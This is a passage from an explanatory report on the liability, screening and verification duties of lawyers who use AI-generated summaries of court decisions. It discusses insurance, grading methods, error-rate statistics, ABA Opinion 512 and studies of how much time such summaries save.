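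The law limits how much of this risk a lawyer can pass to a client. In England, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from excluding its liability to a consumer for careless work, and similar terms with business clients must be reasonable. Under the American model rules, a lawyer may not limit malpractice liability in advance unless another lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. A disclaimer that accurately describes the work is therefore more useful than one that tries to exclude liability for doing it badly.

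### Claims and findings so far

In October 2025, lawyers at the American firm Faegre Drinker (2025) wrote that malpractice claims involving AI were becoming more common, and the survey in Insurance Business also found such claims emerging. But most publicised examples involve lawyers who filed invented citations. None of the claims, disciplinary reports or court cases described here concerns a summary that a lawyer used only for advice. That is weak evidence of how often such advice goes wrong, because clients may never discover the error and insurers can settle claims privately.

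An insurer sued OpenAI in the United States after a woman used ChatGPT to challenge a settlement and then to help her file 21 motions, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. The insurer's complaint treats ChatGPT's output as bad legal help, but no lawyer was using it to advise a client, and the dispute came to light through court filings.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. The issues under investigation include inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. In August 2026, the SRA issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*. The first harm it lists is a poor outcome for a client after inaccurate information or advice, but every case it discusses comes from a court or tribunal, which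 suggests that regulators, too, hear mostly about errors that a judge has noticed.

### Whether insurance pays

Professional indemnity insurance covers firms against claims by their clients, so the insurer will often pay most of the loss. The firm pays the excess, which is the first part of each claim, and may pay higher premiums later.

English clients have fairly strong protection. The SRA requires the firms it authorises to carry insurance, and under the *Participating Insurer's Agreement* the policy must meet the SRA's minimum terms. Insurers may use only the exclusions listed in those terms. One exclusion covers cyber risks, and Solicitors Journal expects disputes over its scope as firms' technology changes. It should not apply to an ordinary claim for bad advice just because the lawyer got the advice from software, but insurers may argue that it does.

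Repeated errors are a bigger problem than isolated ones. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan discuss a report which warns that one flaw in a widely used AI platform could cause many claims at once, and that insurers may strengthen their aggregation clauses, which determine when several claims count as one.

Suppose a firm saves the faulty summary from Mrs Dunn's case and uses it to advise 40 clients, each of whom loses £120,000, for a total of £4.8 million. If the policy pays up to £3 million per claim and the insurer can treat all 40 claims as one, the firm must pay at least £1.8 million itself. If the claims count separately, the firm pays 40 excesses, which come to £400,000 at £10,000 each, and the insurer pays the rest. The result a court would reach depends on the policy wording and on how closely the 40 matters are related.

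Most American states do not require lawyers to have malpractice insurance. IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* quotes a broker who says the vast majority of malpractice policies have no express AI exclusion. But sources told Insurance Insider US for *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* that law firms could be among the first to face tighter wording.

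An insurer might also refuse to pay without relying on an exclusion. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, warns that an insurer might argue that a lawyer who relied on unverified output never provided a "professional service". If courts accepted this, policies would not cover the cases where the lawyer had been most careless, and clients of small firms with little money could win in court and still collect nothing. The argument is questionable, because malpractice usually means giving careless legal advice.

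### The junior, the partner and the firm

In *Cork*, three lawyers handled the false rule and none checked it. The junior sent the draft letter to a senior associate and a partner without telling them that AI had written it. The partner assumed the quotation was accurate and replied that the documents looked "good to go". The senior associate then gave the letter only a cursory look because the partner had already approved it. She had searched for such a power herself without finding one, and assumed that the junior had found it.

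The tool had warned the junior more than once to check the wording on the government's legislation website, so the junior had the best reason to be suspicious. Neither supervisor saw those warnings, but both had more experience and the authority to stop the letter. Mullen had no statement from the junior and made no final findings of fact. According to Gatehouse Chambers, he publicly admonished the two supervisors and the firm.

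Pinsent Masons also paid its former clients' extra costs, including the cost of new solicitors. A client with a larger loss would normally sue the firm, because the firm made the contract and, as an employer, is liable for its employees' negligence at work. English employers can in theory recover such a loss from a careless employee, but they rarely try.

Under the firm's AI policy, staff were "responsible and accountable" for work they produced with AI, and a qualified person had to check client work. A rule like this may help a firm discipline someone who ignores it, but it cannot transfer the client's claim to a junior. The SRA holds supervisors accountable and makes a firm's managers jointly responsible for the firm's compliance with SRA rules.

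It makes practical sense for the firm to bear the loss, because a junior cannot choose the firm's software, set the time available for checking or buy its insurance. The senior associate in *Cork* told the court that she had not known about AI hallucinations, although the firm was already piloting a tool that could produce them. The taskforce also thinks professionals should make sure that a system has been tested enough for the task. A firm that gave Mrs Dunn's lawyer a summarisation tool without testing whether it left out exceptions could therefore be at fault before he used it.

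## How should legal experts test a summarisation tool before others rely on it?

Screening means that legal experts test a tool before a firm or court lets other people rely on it. It can show whether a tool tends to leave out exceptions like the one in Mrs Dunn's case, but not whether the particular summary a lawyer is reading has left one out.

### Why the testers have to know the law

In *Stavropoulos and Others v. Greece* (2020), a registry office had written "naming" next to a girl's name on her birth record, which implied that her parents had not had her christened. The European Court of Human Rights found that this interfered with the family's freedom of religion. Such an interference can be justified if it has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. The Court found that no Greek law required the note, so Greece failed the first condition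 and the Court declined to examine the other two.

In 2023 the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the Court belongs, tested summaries of this judgment that an expert had prepared with ChatGPT. According to the Greek version, printed in the Council of Europe's *Report on the Workshop on summarisation of judicial decisions*, the Court found that the interference failed all three conditions.

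An engineer comparing that summary with the judgment would find the right case, outcome and list of conditions, and could easily take the extra detail for a harmless paraphrase. A human rights lawyer would recognise that it misstates the holding. If the note failed only because no law required it, Greece could pass a law requiring it and defend that law on the other two conditions. Such a law would probably fail too if the Court had also held that the note was unnecessary in a democratic society.

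Engineers can also make the opposite mistake. A summary of *Orrin* might say that the tribunal "cancelled the demand for repayment" instead of "allowed the appeal". The two have the same effect in *Orrin*, but in another case the tribunal might allow the appeal and send the matter back for a new decision.

Testers should also be lawyers who specialise in the area of law being summarised. The *Guide for Using Generative AI in the Legal Sector* (2026) from Singapore's Ministry of Law advises lawyers to examine generated text more closely when it is outside their field, because it can be convincing and wrong. A tax specialist would catch a reversed outcome in a housing case but might not know which exception housing lawyers argue about.

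### Where the duty comes from

Lawyers' duty to screen tools follows from their more general duties. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit wrote that lawyers should not use a technology without knowing how it can contribute to errors. A firm with hundreds of lawyers can hardly expect each of them to find this out alone, so its managers need to arrange a test. A guide from Singapore's Ministry of Law similarly makes users ultimately responsible for choosing suitable tools. The guide is expressly non-binding, but the underlying conduct rules, which require competence and diligence, do bind Singapore's lawyers.

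These general duties are legally binding but not detailed. A court or regulator usually applies them after something has gone wrong, by asking whether the firm took reasonable care. A firm that had graded 60 summaries would then be in a much better position than one that had only watched a sales demonstration.

The advice for courts is more specific but has less force. CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, surveyed European court systems in October 2025, and 46% of the 33 respondents said their courts used generative AI. Summarising documents was among the most common uses. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) call for rigorous evaluation before any use and gradual introduction through pilots. They leave structured summaries of judgments to the last of three phases, after a positive evaluation of the earlier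 ones. Even then, a judge must verify each summary. Most of this advice uses the word "should", and guidelines do not bind states as a treaty would.

The same guidelines list what a court's contract with an AI supplier should cover, including data protection, security audits and liability for failures. The list does not include testing the tool's accuracy on the court's own decisions. A court that wants such a test has to write it into the contract, ideally with a right to test each new version before staff start using it.

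The European Union's AI Act is binding and requires "high-risk" systems to be appropriately accurate. These include systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, so the category could cover some summarisation tools, though not law firms' own research tools. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) says the main high-risk duties, postponed from mid-2026, will apply only from December 2027. It also finds that countries have no systematic way of collecting data on what AI does in their courts.

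### The method for the Supreme Court of Cyprus

None of these sources explains how to run a test. *AI Tools for the Automatic Summarisation of Judicial Decisions in Greek*, which Ragazzi (2024) drafted for the Council of Europe, gives the most detailed public method. The Supreme Court of Cyprus wanted help with its law reports. It had unusually good material for a test because legal experts had already summarised about 17,500 of its Greek-language decisions.

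The tester runs the tool on some of these decisions. Legal experts then score each generated summary on a grid by comparing it with the expert summary of the same decision. The table pairs each item on the grid with an error it should catch, mostly from cases described earlier.

| Item on the grid | An error it should catch |
|---|---|
| Number of factual mistakes | The invented date in the *Orrin* summary |
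| Main conclusions of the court | An appeal that the tribunal allowed, reported as dismissed |
| Important facts | A statement that Ms Orrin reported the move by text message |
| Parties, and later references to them | The Indian contempt summary that named the lawyers as the people convicted |
| Thematic keywords | A benefits case labelled as a dispute between landlord and tenant |
| Grounds of appeal | A ground that nobody argued |
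| Legal doctrine and precedent cited | A case cited for a rule that it overruled |
| Confusion of the lower court's decision with the Supreme Court's | The trial court's finding in *Doo v. Packwood*, reported as the appeal court's |
| Relevant information missing | The exception in Mrs Dunn's case |

The tester then rewrites the prompt to deal with the errors, produces new summaries and asks the experts to score them again. This continues until the scores settle at a level the experts accept.

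The next step is to automate the scoring. Software uses a formula to score how similar each generated summary is to the expert one, for example by turning both into lists of numbers and comparing them. The tester adjusts the formula until its scores match those of the experts. The experts then check the summaries and the automated scores on a random sample. A court could use the formula to compare several tools on far more decisions than its experts could read. But as the example with "affirmed" and "reversed" showed, the formula could match the experts on most summaries and still miss the worst errors.

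The grid is a good starting point because most of its items cover things a lawyer would act on. It has no item for an obiter remark or a dissent presented as the holding, which matters in a country whose lower courts follow Supreme Court precedents. It also counts mistakes without weighing them, so a wrong hearing date adds as much to the total as a wrong sum of damages.

Another weakness is that the experts compare the generated summary with the expert summary instead of the decision. If the expert made a mistake, as Davis did with *Hawley*, a generated summary that gets the point right will lose marks. If both summaries leave out the same exception, the comparison won't reveal it.

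The method does not set aside any decisions for a final test. After ten rounds of changes, a prompt may work much better on the practice decisions than on others, so the experts should do the final scoring on decisions that nobody used to improve it. Ragazzi also sets no sample size or pass mark and leaves the experts to agree on what is good enough.

### What the pilot measured

The Council of Europe tried an early version of this approach at a workshop in Nicosia in May 2023. The participants, who were IT experts and representatives of several countries' court systems, received two summaries of *Stavropoulos*, one written by the Court's staff and the other by GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. They scored five parts of each summary from 0 to 2 for correctness and clarity.

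In English, the ChatGPT-assisted summary averaged 1.8 and the original 1.6, and a slight majority of participants thought a person had written the ChatGPT-assisted one. In Greek, the ChatGPT-assisted summary averaged 1.4 and the original 1.8. Greek was harder for the model partly because each token held little more than one character of Greek, compared with about four of English, so a prompt could fit only about a quarter as much Greek text.

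Ragazzi concluded from the preliminary tests that GPT-3.5 was close to human level on short decisions in English. That is a lot to conclude from one judgment, with eleven people scoring the English summaries and three the Greek ones. The Council of Europe acknowledges that the Greek scorers already knew which summary was the original.

The test also measured the expert's work along with the tool's. The expert who prepared the summaries fed the judgment to the model in parts, asked follow-up questions, kept only the answers that seemed good enough and edited the result, using the original summary as a guide. The Greek version took about three hours. The test therefore shows what a patient person could produce with GPT-3.5 when a good summary already existed, whereas a lawyer usually has less time and no summary to work from.

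The scores for the legal part of the Greek summaries are the most worrying. That part of the ChatGPT-assisted version contained the misstated holding, yet both versions averaged 1.7 for correctness. With three scorers and a top mark of 2, that average means two of the three gave full marks. The workshop report does not say whether the scorers read the judgment, and without reading it they could not have known that the Court had declined to examine two of the conditions.

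The scorecard also had no mark for completeness. The Court awarded the family €10,000 in damages and €1,800 for costs. Both English summaries left out the costs, but the ChatGPT-assisted one still scored 1.9 for correctness on remedies.

The pilot's blind scoring is worth copying. The English scorers graded a human summary alongside the generated one without being told which was which, so the results at least allow a comparison.

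### Choosing the decisions

A sound test starts with a random sample of the decisions people will use the tool to summarise. Hand-picked decisions tend to be famous, well written or already familiar to the graders. They may also have been in the model's training data. *Stavropoulos* was three years old at the time of the workshop and its summary was online, so GPT-3.5 may have seen both the decision and the summary. Testing on recent decisions avoids most of this problem.

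A random sample may contain few of the decisions that cause the most trouble, so the testers should add some, such as decisions with many issues, a dissent, a long account of a rejected argument or, like *Stavropoulos*, a question that the court left open. They should report the results for these decisions separately because, like the *LexAgentHallu* results, they are a poor guide to how a tool performs in ordinary work.

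Experts should also test the tool with the prompts that lawyers will really use. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) asked models to summarise decisions from the viewpoint of different people, such as a defence lawyer or a judge. Human graders overwhelmingly found that the summaries written for one side's lawyer favoured that side. A tool that passes with a neutral prompt could still produce slanted summaries for a lawyer who asks for "the points that help my client".

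Enthusiasts tend to write better prompts than their colleagues, so a firm should not leave the trial to them. The Superior Court of Quebec's *AI Pilot Project Summary of Results* describes a 98-day pilot for which the court chose 22 volunteer judges from different regions and areas of law, with different levels of comfort with technology. The pilot's AI assistants did tasks such as translation, not case summaries, but a summarisation test would also benefit from a similarly varied group of testers.

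### Grading the summaries

Graders should read the decision first and list the points any adequate summary must contain, much as the experts in the second Italian tax study did. A grader who starts with the summary will tend to read the decision as the summary describes it, and is then especially likely to miss an omission.

Ragazzi warns that users may come to feel that "the machine can think on my behalf, so I can stop thinking". CEPEJ describes a "bubble effect", in which a judge who is impressed by a system's apparent accuracy stops consulting the original documents. Graders can become complacent too, particularly after 40 good summaries in a row. Testers can measure this by adding deliberate errors to some summaries, such as deleting a condition, and counting how many the graders catch.

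At least two people should grade each summary independently, and neither should have chosen the tool or written the prompt. *Nyay-Darpan* (2025), a project on Indian consumer law, kept its evaluators separate from the people who wrote the instructions. The evaluators graded 150 summaries from each model, but in only one round, so nobody could measure how far they agreed. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

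Measuring agreement is harder than it sounds when most summaries are good. Suppose that two graders read the same 100 summaries and each finds two with serious errors, but not the same two. They agree on 96 of the 100, although they never agree about an error. If each had marked two at random, they would also have agreed on about 96%, because 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.961. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

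κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In this example it is slightly below zero.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar result. Three people graded models' reasoning about European human rights cases and agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of the reasoning was present, but a version of kappa for three graders was only 0.14. The researchers attribute the low figure to nearly every item getting the same mark. Piccioli and colleagues, whose two experts gave identical scores 64% to 100% of the time depending on the quality they were scoring, also warn that kappa is unstable when nearly all marks are the same. They are right, but the high percentages are uninformative about errors for the same reason.

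It is simpler to report how many errors each grader found and how many both found. If one finds ten, the other finds eight and four of those are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. For summaries, the estimate is probably too low because the graders often miss the same errors.

Clearer instructions can improve agreement. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts' agreement on the correctness of answers to legal questions improved by 11% when they scored each point separately instead of marking the whole answer out of five. Some disagreement will remain because experts can reasonably differ on which facts matter. Dou and colleagues used three annotators for the ten longest summaries in their study and a fourth person to settle differences, which is a sensible way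 to handle disputed errors.

The graders also need to rank errors by seriousness, using definitions they agree on before they see any results. They could define a serious error as one that could lead a competent lawyer to give different advice or to cite the decision for something it does not establish. The missing exception in Mrs Dunn's case would qualify, but a wrong hearing date usually would not. An error about a date can still be serious if a time limit runs from that date, so graders should consider each error's effect as well as its type.

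### What a clean result proves

Suppose that the graders find no serious errors. If the tool's true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen summaries contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A tool with a higher error rate than this would show no errors in the test less than 5% of the time, which is what statisticians mean by 95% confidence.

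The table also shows what that error rate would mean for a lawyer who reads ten summaries, if errors are independent. The last thing it shows is how long the grading would take if two people each spent two hours on every summary.

| Summaries graded, with no serious errors | True error rate could still be about | Chance of at least one serious error in ten summaries at that rate | Grading time |
|---|---|---|---|
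| 20 | 15% | 80% | 80 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 40% | 240 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 1,200 hours |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But a small test is very weak evidence. A tool that gets one summary in 20 seriously wrong has a 36% chance of making no serious errors in a test of 20 summaries.

The upper limit on the error rate is higher if the graders miss errors. If they caught only 80% of the planted errors, a clean result on 300 summaries could still mean an error rate as high as about 3 ÷ (0.8 × 300), or 1.25%. Even with perfect graders, one serious error among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The firm should therefore set its pass mark before the test, or it will be tempted to explain away a single error.

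Grading the summaries costs far more than generating them. Ragazzi estimated that summarising a year's decisions for the Cyprus Law Reports with the most expensive version of GPT-4 would cost at most $728 in fees. At £100 an hour, 1,200 hours of lawyers' time would cost £120,000. That expense is hard to justify for a tool that only helps lawyers decide what to read, but much easier to justify for one that thousands of clients' cases will depend on.

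The result also applies only to the version the graders tested. A vendor can replace the model behind a product without renaming it, and as the National Law Review points out, experience with a tool last week may not predict its reliability today. Newer models are usually better on average, but they can still have new weaknesses. The testers should record the model, prompt and settings, and retest when any of these changes, using a fresh random sample as well as the old hard cases.

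### Other courts and areas of law

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that the test decisions are drawn at random from the same group as the decisions lawyers will later summarise. Finding no errors in summaries of 300 tax decisions therefore gives no statistical limit on the error rate for immigration decisions. The judges may write differently, the important exceptions may appear in other places, and an error that is harmless in one field may be serious in the other.

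Even similar courts can structure their decisions differently, which affects how easily software can summarise them. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights have headings that correspond to the parts of a summary, so a tool can handle them one part at a time. Decisions of the Supreme Court of Cyprus also follow a regular order but have no headings, which makes it harder for software to tell the grounds of appeal from the court's conclusions.

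A sample that mixes areas of law can still include too few decisions from one of them. If 280 of the 300 decisions concern tax and 20 concern immigration, finding no errors puts the upper limit on the overall error rate at about 1%. For immigration alone the upper limit is 3/20, or 15%, and an immigration lawyer should go by that figure.

The French Court of Cassation, the country's highest court for civil and criminal cases, tested its software on the kind of decision it wanted to process. The court publishes only about 10% of its decisions. It trained the software on about 145,000 existing summaries to write short summaries and suggest keywords, then tried it on about 800 unpublished decisions. People confirmed the results as correct in about 75% of cases. Testing only on published decisions might have given a higher figure, but it would have been less useful for judging how well the software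 handles unpublished ones.

One firm's test results can apply to another firm if both use the same version of the tool and the same prompt on decisions from the same court. Small firms that cannot spare 1,200 hours could therefore share the work, perhaps through a bar association. If twenty firms each graded 15 randomly chosen summaries, they would have 300 in total.

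## How much must a lawyer check once the summary is in hand?

Even after a firm has screened a tool, a lawyer has to decide for each summary whether to open the decision and how much of it to read. Most official advice leaves this to the lawyer's judgment.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of professional conduct, which states adapt into binding rules. Its ethics committee publishes opinions on what the model rules require. These carry weight but do not bind lawyers by themselves. Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, was the committee's first on generative AI.

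According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, the committee wrote that lawyers should never rely on generated output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. Output from a tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on its results.

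The committee gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer first tests the tool on some of them and finds the summaries accurate, the lawyer may not have to review the whole set by hand.

The committee was stricter about court filings. Before submitting anything, lawyers must review the output, including its analysis and citations. They must correct misstatements of law, misleading arguments and any failure to mention controlling authority (decisions the court must follow). This last duty is demanding because a lawyer can't find a missing decision by checking the ones cited.

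Mississippi's state bar copied the passage about needing less checking into its own ethics opinion and told lawyers to "trust but verify". National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026) criticises both bodies. It describes how a lawyer who has used a legal research tool for some time without seeing it invent a case could take the passage as permission to check less, and then file a fake citation. The ABA committee had itself called generative AI "a rapidly moving target", so a good record with an earlier version is weak evidence about the current one. The article concludes that lawyers must independently verify citations, quotations, holdings and case analysis, and that prior experience cannot justify doing less.

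The criticism of relying on prior experience is convincing, because a lawyer learns whether summaries are accurate only by comparing them with the decisions. A lawyer who has relied on 200 summaries without checking any has no relevant experience. Checking 20 and finding no errors provides a little, but by the 3/*n* calculation the error rate could still be about 15%.

The ABA has a reasonable defense. The committee wrote only that such tools "may" need less checking, and it kept a full review for court filings, so the lawyer who files the fake citation would be ignoring the opinion. Lawyers also have limited time, and many would probably ignore a rule that demanded the same check for a reading list as for an appeal brief. The opinion lets lawyers "draw on the expertise of others", as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes, so a lawyer could rely on a firm's proper screening results instead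 of a personal impression.

The two sides disagree less than the article's tone suggests. Its final advice is to verify output "according to risk", and it accepts that testing a sample can support an initial sorting of documents. They disagree mainly about whether a tool's good record can excuse a lawyer from opening a decision when the holding will affect someone's rights. It shouldn't, because the record describes the average summary, and the client's case may depend on a single summary. Lawyers may also have no record to consult. *Hallucination-Free?* pointed out in 2024 that lawyers needed specific data on each tool's risks to meet their duties, and that no legal AI company had provided any.

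### From contracts to decisions

Suppose a company is buying a chain of 200 shops and wants to know which leases let the landlord end the tenancy early. Its lawyer checks 20 summaries, finds no mistakes and relies on the other 180. The error rate could still be 15%, in which case about 27 of those 180 would be wrong. The client might accept that risk if each shop is a small part of the price. The leases probably follow a few standard forms, and the lawyer knows exactly which clause to look for.

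Even for contracts, the National Law Review article finds the ABA's example incomplete. The committee did not mention how much harm a missed provision could do, whether the sample resembles the rest of the contracts, or what happens if the vendor changes the model between the test and the real review.

The example fits decisions less well because some decisions matter much more than others. Of 40 decisions about late notice, one from the highest court may settle the client's case while the other 39 add little. If the summary of that decision leaves out an exception, 39 correct summaries don't make up for it. A random check of ten would include the leading case only a quarter of the time. The lawyer may also not know to look for an exception until they have read the case.

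Sampling works better when a lawyer uses decisions as data. To find out what a tribunal usually awards for a certain injury, a lawyer could check 50 of 500 summaries and use the rest for a rough range, because a few wrong figures will barely move the median. The lawyer still couldn't cite any of the other 450 decisions for a point of law without opening it.

### Which rules bind

Some American rules do bind lawyers directly. *From Process to Evidence* describes Part 161 of New York's court rules, which applies to every lawyer and party in the state's courts, including people who represent themselves. They must "carefully review" filings prepared with AI and "independently ensure" that these contain no fabricated or fictitious material. Their signature certifies the review, and a court can sanction them if they skipped it. The wording is aimed at invented material, and a wrong account of a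 real case is not obviously "fictitious". A careful review should still catch that kind of error, and the Sixth Circuit punished it in *Farris* under older duties.

Most bar guidance explains the duties lawyers already have and creates no new ones. The Alabama State Bar's latest guidance does the same, according to National Law Review's *Alabama’s New AI Ethical Guidance and Its Impact on Legal Departments* (2026).

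In England, the court in *Ayinde* gave the clearest statement of a lawyer's duty to check. It is wider than New York's rule because it covers advice to clients as well as filings. Warning notices and advice from the English regulators help lawyers to apply the conduct rules but do not replace them.

The practice direction of Australia's federal family court applies to proceedings in that court, so advice that never leads to a filing there falls under a lawyer's general duties. In a December 2023 notice, Canada's Federal Court asked parties to declare AI-generated content in documents they prepared for a case. A declaration lets the judge know about that content, but it doesn't show that anyone has read the summarized decisions. Singapore's guide for lawyers is advisory.

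None of this specifies how many of 40 summaries a lawyer should check. A lawyer in any of these countries who gave advice based on a decision they hadn't read would have to defend that choice under a general standard of competence or reasonable care.

### The verification-value paradox

If a lawyer must check every summary against the decision, it is unclear how much time the summary saves. Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand, so AI's net value is often negligible.

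He argues that the models produce statements without determining whether they are true, and that users cannot see how the models reached them. Lawyers, however, are responsible for the accuracy of everything they produce. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls the paradox a hypothesis and adds that mistakes do more harm to clients as lawyers trust AI more. He does not conclude that lawyers should never use AI.

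*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that checking is part of a lawyer's job. It argues that lawyers already check juniors' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page. It claims that many litigators have long relied on headnotes without reading the cases, and criticises Yuvaraj for having no data on how lawyers spend their time.

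A lawyer with more than thirty years in practice disagrees in a comment below the article, saying they have never seen litigators work that way and that searching for an invented case can take a long time because there is nothing to find. Even if the habit is common, it doesn't support the case for AI much, because the Supreme Court rejected it in *Detroit Timber*. The complaint about missing data is fair, but the reply contains no timings of its own.

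A summary saves time only on decisions that the lawyer then doesn't have to read. It saves most of the reading time if it lets the lawyer safely put a decision aside, but adds a few minutes if the lawyer was going to read the decision closely anyway. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, where checking takes little effort, from core legal work, where it takes a lot.

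Clients who pay by the hour also pay for the checking. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into a tool may charge for that time and for the time spent reviewing the result. A client's bill therefore falls only if entering and reviewing together take less time than doing the work without the tool.

### What experiments have found

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested whether summaries make legal reading faster. In 2022, they asked 206 American law students to answer questions about three complaints, the documents that start lawsuits. One randomly chosen group also saw a one-sentence machine-generated summary of each complaint. A second group saw the complaint with words highlighted according to their influence on the model's summary, a third had both, and a fourth had neither.

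| Help the students had | Result |
|---|---|
| None | About 22 minutes on average |
| Summary only | No significant change in time |
| Highlighting only | Under 16 minutes, about 30% less |
| Both | Faster than no help, slower than highlighting alone |

Accuracy on the factual questions was about the same in every group, at 85% to 88%. The one-sentence summaries saved no time, perhaps because they were too short to answer detailed questions about a complaint. A full-length summary might do better. Still, the result suggests that a lawyer who has to read a decision anyway would get more from highlighting than from a summary. Two of the researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, although the contract gave the researchers full academic freedom.

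The students saw only summaries that two attorneys both judged good enough to publish, so the experiment could not show whether the students would have noticed a bad one. Of 100 randomly chosen summaries, 58 satisfied both attorneys and 33 satisfied only one. If trained reviewers disagree this often about a single sentence, a lawyer checking a full summary will also have to make some judgment calls.

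Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test that timed the checking. Two legally trained employees took an average of 148 seconds to review a one-sentence summary of a complaint, or 83 seconds with highlighting. At the slower rate, reviewing 40 summaries would take about an hour and 40 minutes. A decision summary with ten or more statements would presumably take much longer to review than a one-sentence summary.

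A more recent trial at the University of Minnesota, described in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, tested whether AI weakens lawyers' understanding of the law. About 100 second- and third-year law students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo setting out a legal rule from five supplied sources. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI. Both groups then answered six multiple-choice questions without the sources or AI, and wrote a second memo without AI that applied the rule to new facts. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

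University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* found that students who used AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better than the other group's. They also worked slightly faster, taking about 61 minutes on average against 69. The students who used AI did no worse on the multiple-choice questions and wrote better second memos, although the researchers had expected them to understand the law less well.

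In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a reader suggested that AI had outperformed only hurried reading. One of the researchers replied that the sources totaled only 12 pages, that the team had tested the time limit beforehand, and that students without AI used 69 of the 75 minutes on average. An average that close to the limit could also mean that many of them ran out of time.

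The revision task gave more reason for concern. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse because students accepted harmful changes. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under artificially tight deadlines.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an earlier trial by the same law school, in which GPT-4 brought large and consistent gains in speed but only slight and uneven gains in quality. The two trials and the complaint experiment measured speed and quality, but none of them tested how many lawyers would notice a known error in a generated summary of a decision.

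The evidence about who checks is weaker. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked 380 Indian law students how often they checked AI-generated citations. Those who had met fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, while those who had never met one averaged 2.8. A bad experience may make students more careful, in which case better tools would lead to less checking, or careful students may find more fabrications because they look for them. A survey at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

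The same study shows why a lawyer can't save time by checking only the answers a tool seems unsure about. John and colleagues gave three AI systems 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked each for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 on 31.7% of the problems, Perplexity on 15% and ChatGPT on 6.7%. The prompt required a definite verdict, which may have raised the confidence scores.

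The order in which a lawyer reads the summary and the decision can matter too. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can pull a reader's later judgment towards it. They cite a laboratory experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced judges' and students' sentencing choices at least as much as precedent did. A lawyer checking a summary could reduce this risk by reading the decision first, as graders do in a screening test.

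### A time budget for 40 decisions

Suppose a search returns 40 decisions, none with a published headnote. A lawyer needs three minutes to read a generated summary, ten to skim a decision and an hour to read one closely. These times are assumptions, and a long appeal judgment could take half a day. The lawyer keeps ten decisions for an internal note, bases the client's advice on five of them and cites three in court.

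| Use | What the lawyer does | With summaries | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 40 decisions | Reads all the summaries, then skims ten of the 30 rejected decisions; without summaries, skims all 40 | 220 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Internal note on ten | Checks the outcome and the passages behind each point, at 15 minutes per decision | 150 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Client advice based on five | Reads each in full and checks later treatment, at 65 minutes per decision | 325 minutes | 325 minutes |
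| Court filing citing three | Compares every quotation and description with the text and checks later treatment again, at 15 minutes per decision | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Total | | 12 hours 20 minutes | 15 hours 20 minutes |

The summaries save three hours, or about 20%, all of it in sorting. Checking every summary by reading the whole decision would take 42 hours for the 40 decisions, before any of the later work, so Yuvaraj is right that checking everything would eliminate the saving. But a lawyer doesn't have to read all 40 decisions closely to find the five that matter.

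The saving also depends on what else the lawyer could use to sort the decisions. If all 40 had good headnotes, the lawyer could sort them by reading those in the same two hours, and the generated summaries would save no time.

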